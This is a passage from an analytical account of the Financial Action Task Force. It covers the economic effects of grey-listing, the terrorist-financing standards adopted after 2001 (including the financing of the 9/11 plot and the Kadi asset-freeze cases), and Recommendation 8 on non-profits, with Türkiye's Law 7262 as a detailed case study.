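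Suppose a small bank in Abidjan makes its euro payments through an account at a larger bank in Frankfurt, which earns €50,000 a year from the account. When Côte d'Ivoire goes on the list, the Frankfurt bank reviews the account more often, asks about the Ivorian bank's own customers and has a senior manager approve the result. If these checks cost €70,000 a year, the account loses money. The Frankfurt bank may then raise its fees or close the account. In either case, a cocoa exporter in Abidjan who is not suspected of any wrongdoing pays more to receive money from a buyer in Hamburg. The FATF's published policy is against this outcome.

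Investors can make a similar calculation. A lender who expects slower payments and more paperwork in a country may want a higher interest rate or put the money elsewhere.

Some laws require this caution. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries outside the Union, and banks in member states must apply stricter checks to transactions connected with them. The EU list does not always change at the same time as the FATF's. According to Мінфін's *FATF виключила Монако та ще три країни із «сірого списку»* (2026), Monaco, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were still on the EU list in mid-November 2026, more than two weeks after the FATF had removed them from its own, so European banks had to continue the extra checks. Bulgaria, which had been on the FATF's grey list for three years, never faced this problem because the EU list does not include member states.

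American law imposes no general duty of this kind for grey-listed countries, although it requires extra checks on certain accounts held by foreign banks. When the FATF removes a country from the list, American banks may reconsider its risk rating but do not have to lower it. The National Law Review advises banks that keep the rating high to write down their reasons. This is sensible, because otherwise a bank has little incentive to revisit the question.

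### Evidence on what listing does

In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated how capital inflows to emerging and developing economies differed when a country was on the grey list. They used a machine-learning method to choose which of many economic and political variables to control for. They found a large fall in inflows relative to the size of the economy.

In 2016, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, to compare payments to and from listed countries with payments elsewhere. Listed countries received fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not fall. If foreign banks had been closing accounts on a large scale, payments would probably have fallen in both directions, since the same account usually handles both. The drop seems more likely to reflect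 hesitation among people and banks about sending money to listed countries.

The two findings are compatible because one measures capital and the other counts payments. A single cancelled purchase of a mine could deprive a small economy of more capital than the loss of ten thousand family remittances, but it would barely change the number of payments.

Both studies are hard to interpret because the FATF does not pick countries at random. When it listed Lebanon in October 2024, it acknowledged the country's "challenging social, economic and security situation". Investors had strong reasons to leave Lebanon whether or not it was listed, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of the listing from the effect of those conditions. Timing creates an error in the other direction, because the evaluation comes out long before the listing and a careful bank can anticipate the likely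 result and pull back early. A study that compares the months before and after the listing would then miss some of the effect.

It is therefore unwise to multiply the average estimate by GDP for any one country, as local newspapers tend to do when a listing is near. It is also unwise to promise that the money will return. allAfrica notes that Côte d'Ivoire's removal does not guarantee lower borrowing costs or more investment.

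The evidence that governments respond to listing is stronger. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime faster than others. She attributes much of this to the reaction of banks and investors, or to governments' fear of it. A finance minister who has failed for years to get a bill on company registers through parliament can now point to the financial cost of delay.

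The American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) found that the FATF and the IMF had assessed countries almost entirely on formal compliance and paid very little attention to whether the measures achieved anything. Countries under pressure from a list based on such assessments had a strong incentive to copy the required text into their statutes without doing more.

The FATF added judgments about results to its method in 2013, and the current action plans reflect this. Angola, for example, has to show that money-laundering investigations and prosecutions have increased. This is better than counting statutes, but it still measures what officials do. A prosecutor's office can bring more cases by charging shopkeepers with laundering small sums, while the country's largest launderers carry on as before. Neither the number of prosecutions nor the fourteen departures from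 the grey list since October 2024 shows whether less criminal money is moving through those countries, and nobody has found a reliable way to measure that.

### The charge of uneven treatment

Critics of the lists have long complained that rich countries write the rules and poor ones are penalised. The current grey list partly supports this complaint. None of the 18 jurisdictions on it has its own seat in the FATF, although Kuwait belongs to the Gulf Co-operation Council, which has one, and the British Virgin Islands are a British territory. Apart from these two, nearly all are poor or middle-income countries, and several are at war or recovering from one.

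Wealth and membership do not fully protect a country from being listed. Monaco was on the list until October. Bulgaria and Croatia have been listed despite being members of the European Union, and South Africa was a member of the FATF throughout its time on the list. The FATF can point out that it applies the same method to every country, and that the least developed countries mostly get low ratings for effectiveness. If weak institutions cause listings, and poor countries have weak institutions, the list will contain many poor countries even if every assessor is fair.

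But that argument doesn't show whether the method measures the right thing. Assessors rate a country's defences, and a large financial centre with good defences may handle far more criminal money than a small economy with poor ones. The FATF partly acknowledged this with its 2024 asset threshold, which directs its attention to countries whose financial systems are big enough to matter to others.

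The pace of enforcement also differs. Australia took nine years to legislate on the gaps its assessors found in 2015 and was never grey-listed in that time, whereas countries that fail their evaluations normally get one year of observation. Australia's other ratings were good, and listing depends on all of a country's ratings. Even so, letting Australian lawyers legally ignore the rules for a decade weakened the standard's reputation more than a similar gap in Papua New Guinea did.

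Russia is the hardest case. The FATF suspended Russia's membership a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and calls the aggression unacceptable and contrary to its core principles. Ukraine has asked the FATF several times to put Russia on the black list. According to Мінфін's report of October 2024, the file that members considered described Russia's financial and military ties with North Korea and Iran, its funding of private military companies such as the Wagner Group, and the use of cryptocurrency in Russia to finance terrorism. The plenary again declined to list Russia. A listing needs consensus, and the members include China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Saudi Arabia.

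Ukraine's case for listing Russia was largely about illicit finance, and the lists are supposed to record failures to control it. This weakens an otherwise respectable argument for leaving Russia off, which is that a country can wage an unlawful war while its banks follow the rules. If the FATF listed governments for their foreign policy, others would have good reason to distrust its later decisions. But because the FATF decides by consensus, a few members can prevent a listing whatever the evidence, and Haiti lacks such influential allies.

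The FATF has responded to the complaint by changing who attends its meetings as well as its criteria. Jamaica and Nigeria, and later Barbados, Namibia and Thailand, have attended plenaries as guests in their own right. Namibia first attended in October 2026, four months after coming off the grey list. That June the FATF also set up a consultative group with the chairs of the regional bodies. The guest countries can now put their case at plenaries, but the members still make the decisions.

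The tailored assessments agreed in October 2026 may matter more. They are meant to let low-capacity countries put the most useful reforms first. A country with one overstretched prosecutor for financial crime could have him pursue the corruption that drains its budget before it is asked to supervise gemstone dealers. The Tribune reports that Thomson, the FATF's president, presented this as proportionate support that leaves the standards unchanged. The effect will depend on whether assessors give countries credit for doing the important things first or continue to mark them down for everything that has to wait.

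Leaving the poorest countries off the list also protects them only partly. Their low ratings remain public, and a foreign bank can close an account because of them without waiting for the FATF to act. A listed country at least gets a plan, a visit from a team that inspects the results, and an announcement at the end that foreign banks will notice.

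## Since 2001: terrorist financing

When al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, the FATF's standards dealt only with money laundering. Seven weeks later the FATF expanded its mandate to cover terrorist financing, which means providing or collecting funds, from lawful or unlawful sources, for terrorist acts, terrorists or terrorist organisations.

### Seven weeks in 2001

The UN Security Council acted first, passing *Resolution 1373 (2001)* on 28 September under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member state. States had to make it a crime to provide or collect funds intending or knowing that they would be used for a terrorist act. They also had to freeze the assets of people who carried out or helped with such acts, and stop anyone else from giving those people money or financial services. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations'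 *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). Governments had 90 days to report to a new committee on what they had done.

The criminal clause closely follows a 1999 UN convention that few states had then ratified. Governments that had hesitated over the treaty now had to enact its central rule. The Council did not define terrorism, so in practice each government applies the clause to whatever it defines as terrorism in its own law.

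In October the G7's finance ministers welcomed the FATF's decision to hold an extraordinary plenary in Washington "to expand its mandate to combat terrorist financing" (G7 Information Centre). The plenary's main result was therefore settled before the delegates arrived. U.S. Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill told them that the FATF was "uniquely positioned" for this work and asked them to adopt special recommendations (U.S. Treasury).

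The FATF added terrorist financing to its mandate at a two-day meeting on 29 and 30 October 2001. It had taken six years to turn the laundering of proceeds from serious crimes other than drug trafficking from an optional offence into a compulsory one. International Information Programs' *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing* (2001), a State Department page, reprints the FATF's announcement with the text of eight Special Recommendations.

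The FATF added a ninth Special Recommendation in October 2004, according to the OECD's *FATF Targets Cross-Border Cash Movements by Terrorists and Criminals* (2004). In 2012 the FATF merged all nine into the forty Recommendations.

| Special Recommendation | What countries had to do | Main place in the forty since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| I. UN instruments | Ratify the 1999 convention and carry out resolution 1373 and related resolutions | 36 |
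| II. Criminal offence | Make it a crime to finance terrorism, terrorist acts and terrorist organisations, and treat this as a predicate offence | 5 |
| III. Freezing and confiscation | Freeze the assets of terrorists and their financiers without delay, and be able to confiscate money used in or meant for terrorist financing | 6 |
| IV. Reporting | Require banks and other covered businesses to report suspicions that funds are linked to terrorism or meant for it | 20 |
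| V. Cooperation | Give foreign investigators the greatest possible help, and deny suspects a safe haven | 37 |
| VI. Money transmitters | License or register them, including informal networks, and apply the same rules as for other financial institutions | 14 |
| VII. Wire transfers | Make the sender's name, address and account number travel with the payment | 16 |
| VIII. Non-profit organisations | Review the law so that terrorists cannot misuse them | 8 |
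| IX. Cash couriers (2004) | Detect cash crossing the border, stop it if it is suspect or falsely declared, and punish false declarations | 32 |

Several of these rules reach well beyond terrorism, so they also strengthened the FATF's original system against money laundering. The seventh requires the sender's details to accompany a transfer, whatever its purpose. The ninth expressly covers money laundering as well. The sixth brought hawala dealers under the FATF's standards. These dealers take cash in one city and have a partner pay it out in another, often without any bank transfer. The FATF was still working on this in June 2026, when it approved a new report on how criminals exploit hawala and underground banking.

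Members promised to comply by June 2002, and the FATF warned that countries that did not act could face countermeasures. By February, members had finished the first phase of their self-assessment, according to the OECD's *FATF Acts Against Terrorist Financing, Money Laundering and Non-cooperative Jurisdictions* (2002).

Changing the law took longer. *The Financial Action Task Force* (Jackson, 2014), a briefing for the US Congress, summarises IMF and World Bank assessments of 41 jurisdictions from the year or so after the deadline. Countries complied less with the eight new recommendations than with the original forty. The duty to criminalise terrorist financing was among the least observed, and about a third of the jurisdictions had serious deficiencies in freezing assets. Turkey, an FATF member since the early 1990s, had still not fully complied in October 2012, when the FATF announced that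 it would suspend Turkey's membership the following February. The Turkish parliament passed a law just in time to avoid suspension, more than ten years after the original deadline.

### From the source of money to its purpose

McDonell (2012), then the FATF's executive secretary, explained in *Tackling terrorism financing* why a body that specialised in laundering was suited to this work. He told a UN meeting that criminals and terrorist financiers generally move money by the same methods and vehicles, so the FATF's experience would carry over.

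Drug dealers and terrorists both use banks, money transmitters and couriers, and a rule that makes a bank record the sender's name works equally well against either. Their methods overlap less. A drug dealer has a lot of cash he cannot explain, and the laundering rules are designed to detect his attempts to bring it into the financial system. A terrorist's supporter may have only his wages, and he has no reason to hide where they came from.

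To prove terrorist financing, a prosecutor has to show that the accused intended the money to be used for terrorism or knew it would be, rather than trace it back to a crime. The offence is complete once the accused has provided or collected the funds, even if no attack follows. Special Recommendation II makes terrorist financing a predicate offence for money laundering. Money collected for a terrorist group therefore counts as criminal proceeds, and a person who knowingly disguises it can be guilty of laundering.

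Suppose a nurse in Leeds is one of 3,000 people who each give £40 a month to a registered charity that supports clinics in a war zone. The charity collects £120,000 a month and sends £110,000 of it to a partner organisation near the fighting. The partner's manager withdraws cash for wages and medicine and hands £5,000 of it to the local commander of a terrorist group, so about £1.67 of the nurse's £40 has reached the group.

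None of the three banks can see the £5,000 change hands. The nurse's bank sees a standing order to a registered charity. The charity's bank sees thousands of small credits and one large transfer to a region at war, which is normal for a charity that supports clinics there. The partner's bank sees a cash withdrawal in a town where hardly anyone takes cards.

The nurse has committed no crime, because she did not know about the commander. If she had known and had wanted him to have the money, her £40 would have been terrorist financing, but the bank records would have been the same. A police informer in the town might know about the payments, but he does not report to her bank.

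The staff of the 9/11 Commission, the US inquiry into the attacks, described the same difficulty in *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, a chapter of their study of terrorist money. They wrote that a competent fund-raising operation will look to a bank "like a charity sending money to troubled parts of the world", and in part it is one.

A bank could report every such charity, but this would bury the few useful reports. The staff also worried that banks without better signs would rely on religion, nationality or ethnicity, which the staff considered unfair and ineffective. They still accepted these traits as one factor among many in judging a transaction. It is therefore hard for a bank employee to decide how much weight to give these traits, and he probably has no way of learning whether he judged correctly.

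### The money behind the 9/11 attacks

The plot itself is unusually well documented. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, the staff had the plotters' bank statements and transfer records, and used them to check the FBI's investigation independently. Roth, Greenburg and Wille, in *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, present the findings of the whole study. (The commissioners did not formally approve the text.)

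The September 11 plot cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts over nearly two years. Helpers in the United Arab Emirates and Germany wired them about $130,000, in amounts between $5,000 and $70,000. The hijackers also brought cash and traveller's cheques, and some drew on foreign accounts with bank cards. They spent the money on flying lessons, travel, rent, food and car insurance.

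The September 11 hijackers opened their American bank accounts in their real names. One bank employee spent an hour explaining cash machines and wire transfers to two of the plot's leaders. Staff at another branch refused to cash a cheque for one of them because his identity documents showed different addresses, and the bank issued a routine alert about possible fraud. No bank filed a suspicious transaction report, and the 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that even with hindsight none should have.

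The staff thought the controls had not failed, since they were aimed at drug trafficking and large-scale fraud. Investigators and banks later tried to adapt them to terrorism. The FBI drew up a profile from the hijackers' accounts: they came to the bank in groups, called themselves students, received wires from the Emirates, and spent heavily on flight schools and first-class air tickets. At best, this profile might catch a plot exactly like the first. The New York Clearinghouse, a consortium of large banks, worked with investigators for two years on a general profile of terrorist operatives and concluded that they could not produce one.

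It is also hard to stop a group's attacks by cutting its income when the attacks cost so little. The staff estimated that al-Qaeda took in about $30 million a year before 2001, mostly through diverted charitable donations and fund-raisers in the Gulf, and paid about $20 million of this to the Taliban. If governments had cut its income by 90 per cent, the remaining $3 million would have covered at least six plots as expensive as the one in 2001. The 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa cost an estimated $10,000.

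Al-Qaeda's budget fell a good deal after 2001, but it is unclear how much of the fall was due to financial controls. Its expenses also fell, because it no longer supported the Taliban government, and American officials still did not know precisely how much it raised or from whom. The staff thought the controls probably deterred some people and made moving money riskier and more expensive, though they saw no meaningful way to measure this. They judged that cutting off the money completely was "essentially impossible".

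### Customer records as intelligence

The staff made a stronger case for using financial records to find people whom the authorities already suspect. In August 2001 the American government had reason to believe that two al-Qaeda operatives, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were in the country. Both men had accounts in their own names at small banks in New Jersey, which they used until 10 September, and they paid for hotel rooms by debit card. On 27 August al-Hazmi used his card to buy tickets for the flight that he and four others would hijack.

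If the FBI had known about these accounts and obtained the records quickly, it could have found the two men and perhaps followed the payments to other hijackers. This is a guess, and it depends on a fast search and on suspects who bank under their own names. The example is still persuasive, because nobody matched the names the government had with the banks' records of where the cards were being used.

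The example supports identity checks and accurate records more than it supports suspicion reports. The banks had correctly recorded who their customers were, and training would not have made their employees suspicious of a hotel bill. Roth and colleagues found that American agencies had drawn a similar lesson by 2004 and were putting more effort into following terrorists' money than into cutting it off. Jackson notes that the commission itself recommended in its report that tracking terrorist financing "must remain front and center".

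According to the staff's chapter on banks, banks were given the job of reporting suspicions partly because this seemed less intrusive than giving the government free access to everyone's accounts. Investigators who use bank records to locate people need wider and faster access, which reduces privacy. The staff wanted them to get this access through legal process, but a process that takes a month would have been no use in August 2001.

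### Freezing assets without a conviction

Recommendation 6, the successor to Special Recommendation III, covers targeted financial sanctions. These freeze the assets of named persons and bar others from making funds available to them. Sanctions begin with designation, the decision to put a name on a list. The Security Council keeps its own lists, which grew out of sanctions it imposed on the Taliban in 1999 and later extended to al-Qaeda. Under resolution 1373, each government also draws up a national list and considers requests from other governments to add names.

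Banks compare their customers with the lists and freeze the accounts of any match without warning and without delay, which for a name on a UN list ideally means within hours. The customer still owns the money but can use it only for approved purposes such as food, rent or legal fees. To get off the list, he has to apply to the government or UN body responsible, and the FATF requires countries to publish a procedure for this.

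A person's assets can be frozen without a conviction or even a charge. For national lists, the FATF's test is "reasonable grounds" or a "reasonable basis" for believing that the person meets the criteria. Governments defend this by pointing out that a freeze is meant to prevent attacks and has to be quick, and that much of the evidence comes from secret sources. These are good reasons for the initial freeze, but they become weaker with each year that the account stays frozen.

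Al-Barakaat, a money-transfer network that many Somalis relied on after their banking system collapsed, shows what can go wrong. Shortly after the attacks, governments froze its assets and raided its offices around the world because American intelligence linked it to Osama bin Laden. The FBI then examined its books, with help from the United Arab Emirates, and could not establish the link. American prosecutors brought no criminal case over the alleged funding. After its American agents sued, the government returned most of the money it had frozen in the United States, though the Treasury office responsible maintained that it had met the standard of evidence. Roth and colleagues distinguish showing that somebody has "links" to terrorists, such as shared acquaintances or phone calls, from proving that he funds them.

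The leading European case involved Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the Security Council's sanctions committee had listed in October 2001, and a Swedish foundation connected with al-Barakaat. The European Union had copied the UN list into a regulation, which froze their assets in every member state. Neither had seen the evidence against them, and the EU courts had at first declined to examine it because the decision to list them came from the Security Council.

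In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for both. It said that it could not review the Security Council's resolution, but had to check that the EU's own regulation, like any other EU law, respected fundamental rights. It found that the EU had violated their rights to be heard and to effective judicial review, as well as Kadi's right to property. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to them, but left it in force for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

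The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and listed him again. He went back to court, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled in his favour a second time, because the EU had produced no information or evidence to support the allegations he denied. To keep a person on the EU's list, a government must now be able to substantiate at least one of its reasons before a judge.

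The rulings meant that an EU country could not obey both the Security Council and its own courts if the two disagreed. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, a name that the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless the sanctions committee decides unanimously to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. Kadi was removed from the UN list through this process in October 2012, nine months before his second victory in Luxembourg.

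This was an improvement on a system in which any one committee member could block a removal. But the Ombudsperson is not a judge, cannot compel a government to hand over intelligence, and deals only with the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list. A person on a national list depends on the courts of the country that listed them.

### Funding an organisation without funding an attack

Security Council resolution 1373 required states to criminalise the funding of terrorist acts. A month later the FATF's own standard also covered the funding of terrorist organisations. The FATF issued a note to clarify this duty in mid-2004, and the BFSB's *FATF Plenary Report* (2004), a notice from the Bahamian financial industry's board, announced it. Under the note, the offence also covers funding an individual terrorist, and prosecutors do not have to link the money to a specific act. In 2012 the FATF moved this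 rule into the main text as Recommendation 5.

A man might send $60 a month to his brother, a fighter in a terrorist group, for the school fees of his brother's children. He doesn't intend the money for an attack, so he falls outside the criminal clause of resolution 1373. But under Recommendation 5, he commits a crime if he knows that his brother fights for the group.

The argument for the wider offence is that money is interchangeable. A group that receives donations for its schools can spend more of its other income on explosives, and prosecutors can seldom trace specific funds to a specific bomb. But the wider offence also reaches people far removed from violence, and it depends heavily on which groups a government labels terrorist. Some governments have used that labelling power against their critics.

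In March 2019 the Security Council adopted the FATF's version in Resolution 2462, which requires all states to criminalise the wilful funding of terrorist organisations and individual terrorists for any purpose, even without a link to a specific act. Marshall Billingslea, then the FATF's president, wrote in *Financial Action Task Force – 30 Years* (2019) that the FATF's members had "secured as binding international law" the principle that all types of terrorist financing must be crimes. In 2005 the Council had only urged governments to follow the FATF's standards. The 2019 resolution made this rule binding on every member of the United Nations, although the FATF's few dozen members had written it without a treaty.

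The same resolution requires states to respect humanitarian law and human rights when they carry it out, but only urges them to take into account how their measures might affect purely humanitarian work.

### The humanitarian exemption of 2026

Aid agencies had complained about sanctions for years. Where a listed group runs a town, an agency may have to pay the group's water company or a fee at the group's checkpoints to keep a hospital open, and either payment makes funds available to a listed organisation.

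In resolution 2615 of 2021, the Security Council exempted aid to Afghanistan from its sanctions on the Taliban. A year later, in resolution 2664, it exempted humanitarian work from its asset freezes generally, but the exemption for the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list was to lapse after two years. The Council removed that time limit in resolution 2761 of December 2024.

The FATF followed in June 2026, when its plenary amended Recommendation 6 so that sanctions do not block the funds, goods and services required for humanitarian assistance and basic human needs. According to The Statesman's *FATF revises terror-funding sanctions rules, brings humanitarian exemptions into focus*, countries now have to comply with the exemptions in all three resolutions. Assessors previously looked mainly for gaps in a government's freezing powers, but now they also have a reason to criticise a government that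 ignores the exemptions.

The exemption in the three resolutions applies only to the Security Council's own asset freezes, so it does not protect a payment to a group that appears only on a national list. The resolutions leave the criminal offence in Recommendation 5 unchanged, so an aid worker could in principle comply with the sanctions and still face prosecution. They also do not require a bank to make a payment. If the charity in Leeds asks its bank to send £110,000 to a town that a listed group controls, the transfer may now be lawful, but the bank may still refuse because of the cost of checking.

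## Since 2001: Recommendation 8 and the regulation of non-profit organisations

Under Recommendation 8, the FATF's standard on non-profit organisations, countries should stop terrorists from using charities and similar bodies to raise or move money, without obstructing those bodies' legitimate work. The FATF's definition covers organisations that mainly raise or hand out money for charitable, religious, cultural, educational, social or fraternal purposes, or for other "good works". It includes a relief agency that sends medicine to a war zone and a parish fund for a new church roof, but probably not a chess club funded by its members' subscriptions.

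The FATF now wants governments to direct special measures at the non-profits most at risk. Some governments have instead imposed registration, reporting and foreign-funding rules on the whole sector, citing the FATF's standards. Türkiye is an unusually well-documented case because the FATF has rated its rules for non-profits four times since 2019.

### The text from 2001 to 2023

In its eighth Special Recommendation of October 2001, the FATF called charities as a group "particularly vulnerable" and wrote that countries "should ensure that they cannot be misused", according to the text that International Information Programs reprinted. The FATF had in mind sham charities, legitimate charities that terrorists use to channel their own money, and donations that someone secretly diverts.

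The recommendation's claim that non-profits were particularly vulnerable to abuse had some basis, since al-Qaeda had taken much of its income from diverted donations. But it generalised from a few organisations to the whole sector, and it required governments to ensure that no charity could ever be misused. No government can guarantee that, so one that took the wording seriously could always justify another rule.

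The FATF's *Interpretative Note to Special Recommendation VIII*, which the American legal centre ICNL published, opens by praising the "vital role" of non-profits. It then lists measures such as registration, annual accounts and checks on the partner groups that receive the money. The FATF meant these mainly for organisations that control much of the sector's money and do much of its work abroad. A ministry drafting a law could easily drop that limit, because restricting the rules to large organisations requires a threshold.

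The FATF has since renumbered the standard once and rewritten it twice:

| Version | Which non-profits it concerns | What countries should do |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, Special Recommendation VIII | The whole sector, as "particularly vulnerable" | Review their laws and ensure that terrorists cannot misuse non-profits |
| 2012, Recommendation 8 | The same | The same |
| 2016 | Those that the country has identified as vulnerable | Review their laws and apply focused and proportionate measures to these organisations |
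| 2023 | Those within the FATF's definition, according to their risk | Assess the risks and have focused, proportionate and risk-based measures, without unduly disrupting legitimate work |

CFATF's *Recommendation 8*, the copy kept by the FATF's Caribbean regional body, shows that the claim about non-profits' vulnerability survived the 2012 renumbering. The FATF's own research later called the claim into question. In June 2014 the FATF published a study of how terrorists abuse non-profits. The most attractive targets were organisations that provide services close to an active terrorist threat, according to FATF's *Public Consultation on the Revision of the Interpretive Note to Recommendation 8*. Such organisations have useful resources, work over a wide area and can reach vulnerable people. This description fits a charity that runs clinics near a front line, but not a parish fund for church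 roof repairs. The FATF gave the public three weeks in November 2015 to comment on a revision, and removed the claim from the Recommendation the following year.

In November 2023 the FATF revised Recommendation 8, keeping the general approach of 2016 but making it more explicit. The FATF's *Amendments to the text of Recommendation 8 and its Interpretive Note*, a marked-up draft, replaces the instruction to review laws with one to identify the relevant organisations and assess their risks. ECNL (2023), a European centre for non-profit law, explains in a guide to the changes that countries now have to repeat this exercise periodically.

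Philea's *Revision of FATF Recommendation 8 reflects asks of non-profit and philanthropy sector* notes that governments need not make charities file suspicious transaction reports or check their customers as banks do, and may not need to add any measures where a charity's own controls are good enough. The Hindu's *FATF trying to prevent overuse of counter-terror financing rules in non-profit sector* reports that in the draft the FATF described measures out of proportion to the assessed risk as "not in line with Recommendation 8".

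The accompanying guidance was the first of its kind to include examples of what governments should not do, according to FATF's *Best Practices on Combating the Abuse of Non-Profit Organisations*. There is also a security argument for restraint, because charities may help prevent terrorism by supporting people whom extremists might otherwise recruit, as FATF's *Best Practices Paper on Combating the Abuse of Non Profit Organisations* (2023) points out.

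Some aid agencies object to having a separate Recommendation for non-profits. The Norwegian Refugee Council has argued that it presents the entire sector as a heightened risk, whereas the risk-based approach would let governments and banks decide which charities, if any, need special attention. The 2016 and 2023 revisions address part of this complaint. But car dealers, for example, still have no equivalent Recommendation, although their exports to a war zone could also finance a terrorist group.

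### What assessors look for

In a mutual evaluation, assessors check a country's rules for non-profits against six criteria and then give one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The table sets out the criteria with the findings on Türkiye, which come from FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2019), the full evaluation, and FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2023), a follow-up report:

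| What assessors look for | Türkiye in 2019 | Türkiye in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The country knows which non-profits are at risk, and its rules fit that risk | It had identified them, but its audits did not deal with terrorist financing | Mostly met, but some rules for the whole sector were disproportionate |
| Officials advise charities and donors and develop good practice with them | No procedures for this | Met |
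| Supervision follows the risk | Supervisors looked mainly for fraud and mismanagement | Met |
| Officials monitor compliance and can impose suitable penalties | Many penalties were too low | Mostly met, but some new penalties were disproportionate |
| Agencies share information and can investigate | In place | Met |
| Foreign investigators have somebody to contact | In place | Met |
| **Grade** | **Partially compliant** | **Largely compliant** |

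A government that wants a better rating must have a law in force before the assessors' deadline. In 2021, assessors disregarded Turkish regulations published after the cut-off for submissions. A parliament can quickly pass a rule covering every association, but a rule limited to those at risk takes longer because someone must first identify them.

Türkiye's civil-society directorate, which is part of the interior ministry, uses a points system to sort associations into high, medium and low risk. The heaviest weights go to the money they send or receive abroad, the type of work they do and their annual revenue. To score them, the directorate needs some information from every association, even though it will leave most of them alone. An annual return with a few figures would probably be enough. It is harder to see why the directorate needs advance notice of each transfer, and Türkiye's 2020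 law went further than that.

### Law 7262

The 2019 evaluation gave Türkiye (then officially Turkey in English) several reasons to legislate. The most urgent had nothing to do with charities: the country had no legal basis for enforcing the UN's sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, and the FATF rated it non-compliant on that subject. In December 2020 parliament passed Law 7262 on preventing the financing of the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, which took effect on the last day of the year. The law also amended six others, including those on associations and on collecting donations. The changes for non-profits included the following:

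- Associations must notify the directorate of certain aid that they send abroad or receive from there, and in some cases need permission.
- The maximum fine for collecting donations without permission rose from 700 to 100,000 lira, or 200,000 lira for collecting them online.
- Auditors select associations according to a risk assessment, and anyone who withholds documents from them risks three months to a year in prison or a court fine.
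- An association that makes a payment above 7,000 lira outside the banking or postal system risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of the amount.
- The interior minister may suspend board members or other officers if prosecutors charge them with laundering, terrorist financing or a drug offence committed through the association. If the minister thinks this is not enough, he may ask a court to suspend the association's activities.

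Suppose an association in Izmir protects wetland birds and has never worked near a border. If it sends €500 to a partner in Greece for nest boxes, it must notify the directorate first. If it pays a local carpenter 9,000 lira in cash, it exceeds the 7,000 lira limit on cash payments, and the authorities can fine it up to 900 lira. The limit did not change as the lira fell, so its value dropped from more than €700 when the law was passed to about €330 by 2023. The rule therefore came to cover smaller payments, though nobody had decided to extend it.

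The power to suspend board members worries critics most, because the minister can use it as soon as a prosecution begins. A relief association's treasurer who is charged and then acquitted two years later may have spent those two years off the board. Terrorism cases are common in Türkiye. The 2019 evaluators noted many investigations and found that requests from prosecutors and courts to MASAK, the country's financial intelligence unit, had risen exponentially since the attempted coup of 2016.

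Amnesty International said the government would "almost certainly" use the law against non-profits, according to *Global finance watchdog 'grey lists' Turkey in threat to investment*, a Reuters report carried by Duvar English. *Finance watchdog grey lists Turkey in threat to investment* reports that the European Commission urged Türkiye to adopt the FATF's recommendations and, in the same week, warned that a law based on them endangered civil society. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, also criticised the law in 2021 for restricting associations more than the fight against terrorist financing required.

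The government had a reasonable case on some points. Türkiye has suffered many terrorist attacks, and foreign fighters have crossed it travelling to and from neighbouring wars. Its risk assessment identified humanitarian associations near the southern border as the most exposed, which agrees with the FATF's 2014 study. The evaluators had complained that auditors ignored terrorist financing and that the penalties were too low to deter anyone, and the maximum fine was indeed only 700 lira. The government told the FATF that by 2023 it had not yet used its power to suspend board members, and that it would do so only where there was an immediate risk.

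None of this explains why the notification rules had to cover groups such as bird-watchers in Izmir. The directorate's risk analyses of 2021 and 2022 rated 115 associations high-risk and 1,011 medium-risk. Türkiye has more than 100,000 associations, so by the directorate's count about 99% were low-risk.

The directorate did use this sorting to plan its audits. It audited every high-risk association in 2021 and finished the medium-risk ones in 2022. Auditors fined the heads of some associations, but none of the examples in the 2023 report involves terrorist financing. The examples are failures to give notice of aid sent abroad, to report changes in an association's governing bodies, or to keep proper books. Audits might still deter terrorist financing, and bookkeeping is a poor guide to what happens to cash in a distant town. But failing to give notice of aid sent abroad was an offence only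 because of the notice rule.

### The grey list and after

Bianet's *Finance watchdog FATF 'grey lists' Turkey, Turkey denounces the decision* reports that the FATF put Türkiye on its grey list in October 2021. Most of the reasons did not concern non-profits. But ECNL's *FATF warning against restrictive legislation efforts* records that Türkiye also undertook to supervise non-profits according to risk, to keep penalties proportionate and to avoid discouraging legitimate work "such as fundraising". The FATF's then president, Marcus Pleyer, said that Türkiye needed "a true risk-based approach". The FATF was therefore using its main means of pressure, at least partly, against a law that Türkiye had passed to satisfy it.

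FATF's first review of the new law, *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2021), came a month later. The experts, from Iceland, the United Kingdom and India, found the changes "not targeted or proportionate enough" to focus on the organisations at greater risk. They left Türkiye at partially compliant, the rating it had received in 2019, when its audits did not cover terrorist financing. The rating alone therefore does not show whether a country's rules for charities are too weak or too broad.

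Experts from Portugal and Spain made the next assessment in July 2023. By then the directorate had published guidance for donors, held workshops and narrowed its audits. It had also told its auditors in writing that visits to low-risk associations were not about terrorist financing. These improvements probably spared many associations some anxiety. But the experts called the notification rules disproportionate, along with some of the new penalties, including the power to suspend board members and the prison sentence for withholding documents. The 2021 report had mentioned the new penalties without criticising them. Türkiye still went up a grade, to largely compliant, and would apparently have been fully compliant without the disproportionate rules.

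The FATF removed Türkiye from the grey list in June 2024. It told the government to keep its oversight of non-profits risk-based, according to the statement that KnowYourCountry reproduces.

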